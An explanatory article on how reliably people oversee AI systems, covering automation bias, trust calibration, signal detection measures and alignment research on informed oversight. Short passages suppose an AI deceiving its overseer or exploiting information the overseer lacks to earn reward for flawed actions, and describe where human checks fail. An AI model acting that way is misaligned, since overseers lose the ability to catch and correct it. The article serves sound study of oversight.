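# How Reliable Are People as Overseers of AI? Deception, Backing Down and Trust in Automation

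## What a human overseer has to do, and what reliable means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people the job of noticing, judging and stopping an AI system's mistakes or misconduct before they do harm. Doctors check diagnostic software, caseworkers check algorithms that sort benefit claims, programmers check code that AI systems write, and paid graders check the answers from which chatbots learn. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Whether people can do this job well is an open question, because they tend to trust machines too much, to give way under pressure even when they are right, and both to deceive and to fall for deception.

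*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an assigned person monitors a system and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective, in this framework, to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Even an attentive overseer is therefore ineffective if harms remain as likely and as severe.

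### Four jobs under one name

Approving single actions is the narrowest oversight job. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, pauses before it deletes a file or sends a payment, and a person answers yes or no. A caseworker who signs an algorithm's recommendation to refuse a claim does the same job. The overseer sees one decision at a time, before it takes effect, and often little of what led to it.

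Monitoring a running system means following its action log or written reasoning while it works, and pausing it when it strays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that checking finished output is not enough for agents. Designers build them to handle situations that nobody listed beforehand, so no test before release can cover every sequence of actions, and some actions are irreversible. In practice few people monitor agents as they run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers also work. Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran, and the others glanced at it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had, fairly sensibly, split the work into pieces small enough to check afterwards. Gaube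 and colleagues add that live oversight may not be feasible where many agents interact.

Grading outputs for training is a less visible job. A company shows people a chatbot's answers, asks which are better, and adjusts the system to produce more of what the graders preferred. A bad grade harms nobody directly, but when a grader misses an error, the grade pushes the system towards more answers of that kind.

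Investigating after the fact covers code review, audits and accident inquiries. The developers in the Microsoft interviews talked about this job most. One reads and approves every line of agent-written code for serious projects, while another lets the agent "run wild" on throwaway demonstrations. They described two difficulties. They understand the code only on the surface because they did not write it, and they have to restart the review after every fix because the agent may have changed something else. So they take shortcuts. Many treat the agent's written plan as a true account of what it did, and some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is right.

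### Notice, judge, act, report

Each of these jobs breaks down into the same four steps.

| Job | Notice | Judge | Act | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | See that this request is unusual | Decide whether it would do harm | Refuse it | Record the refusal and the reason |
| Monitoring a system | Spot the odd entry in the log | Tell a fault from a harmless detour | Pause or stop the run | Tell the people who maintain the system |
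| Grading outputs | Find the error in the answer | Weigh how much it matters | Give the low grade | Tell the trainers about a pattern of errors, or a question beyond the grader's knowledge |
| Investigating | Find the trace that the fault left | Work out the cause | Undo the damage, or insist on a fix | Write an honest finding |

Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Reporting also matters in their scheme, because oversight has layers. A radiologist who corrects one wrong scan protects that patient, and may also get the system repaired by reporting the pattern of errors to its developers.

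Over-trust weakens the steps in the first two columns. An overseer who expects the system to be right looks less often and more readily explains away anything odd. Deception undermines the judging step, because the overseer sees the action but accepts a false account of it. Backing down is a failure at the acting step, where the overseer sees and understands the fault but lets it through anyway. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes a common version in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): operators let a system's output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. The overseer's own dishonesty makes the report false, as when a reviewer signs for a check that never took place.

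This mapping is rough. A good enough lie leaves nothing to notice, and a dishonest overseer can skip every step and report having done them all. The three tendencies also don't explain every failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a check worked.

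Each step depends on the one before, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer notices 60% of faults, correctly judges 70% of those, acts on 80% of the ones judged correctly, and honestly reports 90% of the ones acted on. The overseer then completes all four steps for 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 30%, of faults. Although no single rate looks very low, the overseer fails at some step for the other 70%. If the only concern is stopping the fault at hand, reporting doesn't count and the share is about 34%. Improving the weakest step helps most. Noticing 90% of faults instead of 60% raises the four-step total to 45%, while perfectly honest reporting raises it only to 34%. To complete all four steps for 90% of faults, an overseer would need to succeed about 97% of the time at each.

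Multiplying the rates for each step is sound only if each rate is measured on the faults that people handled correctly at the step before. Combining a rate of noticing from one experiment with a rate of backing down from another breaks this rule, because the faults that people notice may well be the obvious ones, which are also easier to judge and to insist on.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

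The hit rate is the share of real faults that the overseer flags, and it means very little on its own. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, participants gave the right answer 58% of the time. Because the AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, each right answer was a rejected recommendation, so 58% was their hit rate. A participant who contradicted the AI every time, without examining the recordings, would have scored 100%.

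An overseer's reliability is how often they stop real faults while letting sound work through, under the conditions of the actual job. Measuring it therefore requires both the share of real faults they stop and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs or actions they wrongly flag.

Those conditions include the base rate, which is how common faults are in the cases the overseer sees. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The overseer has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be good performance in most jobs. The overseer catches 9 of the harmful actions but also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or roughly 22 false alarms for every real catch.

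Accuracy is a poor summary here. This overseer is right about 98% of the time, but someone who approved all 10,000 actions without reading them would catch nothing and still be right 99.9% of the time.

Laboratory studies tend to hide the problem because a researcher with an hour to run an experiment cannot wait for one fault in a thousand. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, an experiment on alarms that help people spot faulty products, half of the products were faulty. The better of its two alarm systems was right 90% of the time when it signalled a fault. If only one product in a thousand were faulty, fewer than one in a hundred of the same system's signals would be right.

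Fewer faults get through when overseers are better or when fewer faults reach them. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed prevent some faults by listing files that the agent may never delete, or by agreeing on a plan with it before it starts. However, each flag is then even less likely to mark a real fault.

Whether an overseer counts as reliable also depends on the comparison. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. The doctors in their study did not consistently meet either standard. While the AI was right 90% of the time, the doctors working with it were right only 81% of the time. Once the AI began to fail, the doctors working with it did better than the AI alone but worse than they did unaided.

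### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and was complete in outline by 1954, gives a way to classify an overseer's failures. In this model, every action raises some suspicion in the overseer. Harmful actions raise more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it measures how well the overseer can tell harmful actions from sound ones. The threshold, or criterion, is the level of suspicion above which the overseer flags an action.

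If both ranges are bell curves of equal width, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the overseer above, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.05), or about 3.3. Keep that sensitivity fixed, move only the threshold, and the same 10,000 actions come out like this:

| When the overseer flags | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Sound actions flagged, of 9,990 | Share of flags that are real |
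|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 52% | 0.05% | 5 | 5 | about half |
| As in the example | 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| On slight suspicion | 99% | 16% | 10 | 1,560 | under 1% |

Telling overseers to be stricter moves them down this table but does not make them better at telling good from bad. Training, better information or more time might improve that ability, which d′ measures.

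Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this framework to AI oversight in general and argue that features of the task, the system and the person can each shift sensitivity or threshold. They extend it to unfairness. A misread scan has a right answer, but somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how many unfair loan refusals an overseer caught or missed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the distinction between sensitivity and threshold to forensic analysts who use AI tools to pick out suspects. Studies that report only accuracy, or only how often people agree with the AI, cannot show whether the tool's design has shifted the threshold. For example, two analysts may be equally accurate even though one overlooks suspects and the other flags innocent people.

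Sensitivity has its own blind spot, which is the base rate. Airport security uses a related measure, A′, to certify the people who read X-ray images of bags. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* gives the formula:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / 4H(1 − F)

A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The formula does not include the base rate, so the overseer in the example scores 0.97 even though 96% of their flags are false.

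A hit rate also describes only the kinds of faults it was measured on. This limit matters more for AI than for luggage screening because a system that is actively deceiving its overseer, unlike one that makes accidental errors, would tend to produce exactly the faults the overseer misses. A hit rate measured on accidental errors would then greatly overstate the overseer's reliability.

### Why alignment research took up the question

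AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, depends on human judgement at two points. In training, people's grades teach the system what counts as good. In safety checks, people approve actions, read logs and decide whether a model is fit for release. A blind spot that graders and checkers share is especially bad, because training can then build in a fault that the checks cannot find. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a broader "dependency trap", in which people want AI most in fields where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to know whether they can rely on the AI there.

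Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an early statement of the issue in his 2016 post "Adequate oversight." In a project summary that Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* for the Future of Life Institute, he granted that meaningful human control can make each decision reflect what an operator wants, but wrote that such control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable. He later illustrated the dilemma in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or can reject whatever people can't understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

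*Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, formalizes the problem. An overseer B rewards an agent A for each action y. The reward B(y) steers A well only if it is an efficient estimate of the action's true value, judged by everything A could work out. If A has information that B lacks, it can earn reward for actions whose flaws B cannot see. This can happen even when B is smarter than A, and people who oversee advanced AI may not be smarter than it. One proposed remedy is to let B inspect A's thought processes, but then B has to understand how A thinks. Taylor et al. (2016) listed informed oversight among eight research topics for aligning advanced systems.

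Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) asked whether humans are good enough judges, and argued that only experiments on humans could answer this. Since AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, they proposed that people play the AI's part. Their main example was debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. They suspected that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, so that it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below. They did not claim to know which side of the threshold people fall on, and warned that the threshold was only an intuition. In an informal trial, a layperson listened to two experts debate theoretical computer science and believed the liar, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never found out. In a second debate, they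 let the judge ask questions. They also hoped that some people might be exceptional judges, as some amateurs are exceptional forecasters, and that training could produce more of them.

Much of this work rests on the optimistic premise that checking is easier than making. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gave the example of a bug in a program, which is much easier to confirm than to find if somebody points to the faulty line and names an input on which it fails. That seems right, but in the example somebody has already noticed the bug. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had no such help. Whether the premise holds for a given job depends a good deal on who, or what, points out the errors.

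### Safeguard or formality

People who design these arrangements tend to start from one of two views. The first is that a person in the loop is a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues report that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final protection, and some evidence supports this view. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and the doctors in the heart-sound experiment corrected some of the failing AI's advice.

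On the other view, the person is a formality. The EDPS contrasts meaningful oversight with a "procedural formality". It cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, used to set school grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Of the four steps, the acting step was therefore zero, so the product was zero however well the group noticed or judged problems. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The EDPS adds that those who deploy a system and those subject to it may both assume that somebody will catch any fault, and so rely on the system more heavily.

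*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also records a deeper objection, which applies even when oversight is well organised. Developers build many of these systems to decide better than human experts, so it is not obvious that an expert could correct them. A system that is better on average can still make mistakes that a person would spot, but how often this happens has to be measured, and the results so far are mixed. Training overseers, or showing them how confident the system is in each output, has helped in some studies and not in others.

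## Trust, reliance and when trust is well calibrated

Overseers can't check everything, so how much they check depends partly on how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as approving a payment because the software recommends it. Trustworthiness is how well the system does the work, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

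Trust and reliance often diverge. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides the advice is still the best option. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. Operators may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. An overseer with a long queue may also approve outputs without trusting them.

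People's answers about their trust predict only a little of what they will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation. Surprisingly, in a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. One laboratory result proves little, but an employer who picked overseers by asking how far they trust machines could easily pick the wrong ones.

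### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms that researchers still use. *Use* is voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to miss its failures or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people still doing it, who are left with whatever tasks the machine can't do.

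Lee and See give examples of operators trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

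Discussions of AI oversight leave out abuse more often than the other categories. Suppose a company gives a clerk's work to an AI agent and keeps the clerk on to approve the agent's actions. If the clerk then approves too readily, the company may call it misuse, but the design of the job caused it. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

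Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability *overtrust* and trust that falls short of it *distrust*. They say trust also needs *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a person trusts a mediocre system nearly as much as an excellent one. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to particular parts of the system (functional specificity) or follows moment-to-moment changes in its performance (temporal specificity).

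A programmer's trust has functional specificity if they trust a coding agent with page layouts but not with encryption. The doctors whose heart-recording AI began to fail needed temporal specificity, because a fair estimate of its reliability from the first ten recordings was badly wrong by the last ten.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust. Performance is what the system has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is why its developers built it, which includes whether it has a motive to lie. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Overseers of today's AI systems usually know the track record best, since even the developers only partly understand how the systems reach their outputs. A good record is decent evidence that a system makes few accidental errors, but weak evidence that it won't misbehave once misbehaving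 would benefit it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| **Machine is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Each row gives a rate:

follow rate = correct advice followed ÷ all correct advice

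override rate = wrong advice overridden ÷ all wrong advice

The override rate is the same as the overseer's hit rate, and the follow rate is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

Suppose a caseworker judges 200 benefit claims, deciding each one alone before seeing a program's recommendation and then giving a final answer. With invented figures, the results might be:

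| Program | Caseworker's first answer | Claims | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The program is right on 160 claims, and the caseworker follows it on 150 of those, a follow rate of 94%. It is wrong on 40, and the caseworker overrides it on 18 of those, an override rate of 45%.

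Schemmer and colleagues object that these rates include cases where the caseworker and the program agreed from the start, so the advice may have changed nothing. They therefore count only the disagreements. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to correct advice, here in 30 of 40 cases, or 75%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right at first keeps their answer despite wrong advice, here in 18 of 24 cases, also 75%.

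The narrower rates help explain why faults get through. In 6 of the 22 wrong recommendations this caseworker accepted, the caseworker gave up a right answer, and a warning against deferring to the program might have helped. In the other 16, the caseworker had made the same mistake as the program, so only more knowledge or better information would help. But the narrower rates are the wrong ones for judging an overseer, because the claimant is harmed in all 22 cases.

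Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The caseworker meets this standard, getting 84% of final answers right, compared with 72% unaided and 80% for the program alone, but still accepts more than half of the program's errors.

Researchers haven't settled on one way of counting reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten counted all advice, ten counted only advice that differed from the person's first answer, and two classified all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. If a person makes the same mistake as the AI and sticks to it, the case is over-reliance under the first method and is left out under the second. In 20 of the studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which an overseer approving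 an agent's actions seldom has time to do.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 30% of the time and rejected wrong advice 72% of the time. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That looks doubtful, because people still accepted wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice. They mostly kept their own answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the rates of accepting correct and wrong advice are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is about 0.04, barely better than guessing.

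A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, for a d′ of about 0.23. This is a small improvement, and the rise in switching to correct advice was only just statistically significant. Their average trust in the AI was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 in the other group, so the explanations seem to have changed people's behaviour but not their trust.

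Explanations can also make people more likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that listed the features behind the AI's verdict. They also made people less likely to reject wrong advice than no explanation did. The estimates were imprecise, with the drop in rejecting wrong advice anywhere from 1 to 25 points, but the pattern looks more like a greater willingness to accept advice than better judgement of it.

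### The overseer who approves everything

Suppose an AI agent is right 99% of the time, and its overseer knows this and approves everything it does. The overseer's trust matches the agent's capability, so it is perfectly calibrated by the simplest definition. If the agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them are harmful and the overseer stops none of them.

Some definitions of appropriate reliance even endorse always relying on the machine. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who concluded that a person who is right 50% of the time should always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. That is good advice for getting as many right answers as possible, but an overseer's job is to catch the 1% of cases the machine gets wrong.

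The person who approves everything is again more accurate. The earlier overseer, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, would be right 97.9% of the time, and so would be the worse choice if all errors were equally bad.

They rarely do. Let p be the share of harmful actions, H the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, M the cost of letting a harmful action through and B the cost of blocking a sound one. Leaving aside the overseer's time, checking beats approving everything when

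H × p × M > F × (1 − p) × B

With the figures above, this comes to M > 2.2 × B, so checking is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 2.2 times as much damage as a needless delay. A deleted database or a fraudulent payment does far more damage than that.

The overseer who approves everything trusts the system accurately on average but doesn't vary that trust from one kind of action to another. If 99% of 10,000 actions are safe, the 100 harmful ones might include 20 among 9,800 routine actions and 80 among 200 unusual ones. An overseer who knew this could find 80% of the harmful actions by examining 2% of the total. This works only if errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't tell apart from correct advice. If all of a system's errors were random, an overseer who only read its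 advice could do no better than follow either the system or their own judgement, whichever was more accurate on average. Catching such errors would take separate checks, such as running the code or phoning the payee.

Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Knowing that a system is right 99% of the time is not enough on its own for any of these.

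### When people trust too little

Researchers have also long documented the opposite error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. After seeing both make the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human. It is reasonable to adjust one's trust after an error, but unreasonable to lose more trust in a machine than in a person for the same error when the machine makes fewer errors.

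*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they are allowed to modify its forecasts, even slightly. This has a drawback for oversight, because letting people make small changes can increase their reliance on a system without improving their judgement of it.

Parasuraman and Riley also trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm's threshold. People learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, so they also ignore its correct warnings. This applies directly to overseers who rely on software to flag suspicious behaviour by an AI.

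More recent reviews have found that aversion to AI is conditional. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled 163 studies covering 82,078 people. People preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought the AI was more capable and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting sales and estimating a painting's age as examples of tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments on 76,142 consumers and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They say this aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

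These results depend on how capable people believe the AI to be. As the systems' reputation grows, aversion should fade and over-reliance should become the more common error, including on tasks where the reputation isn't deserved. Neither review tested overseers specifically, so this is an extrapolation.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

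On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show that adding a person to an AI can lower or raise accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to doubt the AI. Their data fit this hypothesis but don't test it. If true, it would explain why people help least on tasks where the AI outperforms them.

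The type of task also mattered. Choosing among fixed options produced losses (g = −0.27), while creating something, such as a text or image, produced a gain (g = 0.19) that was not significantly different from zero. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

These results describe an earlier generation of AI, mostly systems that sorted cases into categories. A follow-up on generative AI still found a loss, although Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2022–23 studies on their own showed no overall effect in either direction, a hint that the losses were fading. For the follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the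 AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results and shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so the systems it covers are probably well behind the best ones now in use.

Neither meta-analysis settles how well people oversee AI, because both score average performance. A person who prevents one disaster but makes several small mistakes may count as a loss. Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI also assumes that somebody knew in advance which was better. Still, the 2024 pattern is bad news for the most common arrangement, in which the AI recommends and a person decides, as in more than 95% of the systems in that review. Only three of its experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better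 results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two, although the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

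## Automation bias: accepting a machine's wrong answer

A person who decides whether to follow an AI's recommendation can accept a bad one even when evidence against it is available. This tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a pharmacist fills the dose a program recommends although the patient's chart rules it out. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs that triggered no warning.

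Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias starts from a machine's answer rather than a person's own opinion, but it can lead to confirmation bias, since a doctor who has accepted a program's diagnosis may then read every test result as support for it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. A radiologist can be anchored by a colleague's opinion as well as a computer's output, so separating anchoring from automation bias would take an experiment in which some people see the same suggestion under a human name. The medical studies described below compare right advice with wrong advice, all of it presented as coming from a machine, so part of what the researchers call automation bias may be anchoring.

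Deferring to a machine is reasonable when it is the best evidence a person has. A driver in a strange city who follows the navigation system into a dead end has made no error of judgement, unless they ignored a "road closed" sign on the way.

### The flight-simulator experiment

In the founding experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 undergraduates use a simple flight simulator. Each student flew eight sessions of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Across the sessions, 100 events required a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up in full.

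Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid then failed on 12 events. It gave no prompt on six of them, and on the other six it gave a prompt that the gauges or map contradicted.

When the aid gave no prompt for an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time (2.44 of six events, on average), while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts, and only one student followed none.

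| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow, so they get full marks in the third row. The scoring was also lenient on events without a prompt, because any button press counted as noticing.

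Professional pilots made the same mistake in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the crew-alerting system gave a false engine-fire warning, nearly all of them shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators would show a real fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

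In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared. An overseer with similar false memories could honestly report a check that did not happen.

### Is it a bias to follow a machine that is usually right?

The table gives some support to a sceptic. Students with the aid got five more events right out of 100 than students without it, so perhaps following it was sensible despite the 12 failures. On these figures, the aid would have stopped improving students' overall scores only once it was wrong on about a fifth of events, assuming that students kept following it in the same way.

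Some of Skitka's later studies also support doubts about automation bias. In one, 70 students read about an emergency in which the computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and learned how often each source was right. Most followed whichever was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Two similar scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, also produced averages close to zero. People don't seem to prefer computers as such, at least when they can see both readings and know how reliable each source is.

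The errors in the simulator are harder to excuse. The gauges were on the same screen and were never wrong, so once a student had looked at one, the aid's track record no longer mattered. Students with the aid steered no better than the others and rated the work just as hard, so there is no sign that skipping the gauges saved them effort for steering. The pilots broke a rule that they themselves endorsed about an hour later.

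Where deference stops being reasonable depends on how good the person's own check is. Take a yes-or-no question and a machine that is right 90% of the time. If the person's independent check is right 80% of the time, then when the two disagree the machine is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

and the person should give way. If the check is right 95% of the time, the same sum gives 32%, and the person should hold firm. The machine is equally good in both cases. Its general record is one piece of evidence and the check on the case at hand is another, and the bias lies in skipping the check when it is cheap, or ignoring its result.

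Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, analyze automation bias in terms of epistemic deference, which means accepting something as true on another's authority. They also use the concept of a defeater, which is evidence that cancels a reason for believing something. Five quiet fire indicators are a good defeater for one fire alert. A person who defers reasonably stays open to defeaters, and the pilots apparently did not.

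### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

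| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary follow-up tests. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

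Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers did not test how the same radiologists read without AI. The radiologists might have made some of the errors alone. But the 12 cases would have to be very hard for this to explain a 60-point drop.

The suggestions in that experiment invited commission errors. An eye-tracking study covered by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* looked at omission errors. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found dropped from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixed their eyes on those images fewer times and for less time.

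Advice from chatbots has a similar effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation study, gave radiology residents written estimates of cancer risk from ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84% of assessments when the estimate was right and in 67% when it was deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell among residents early in their training but held steady among advanced residents.

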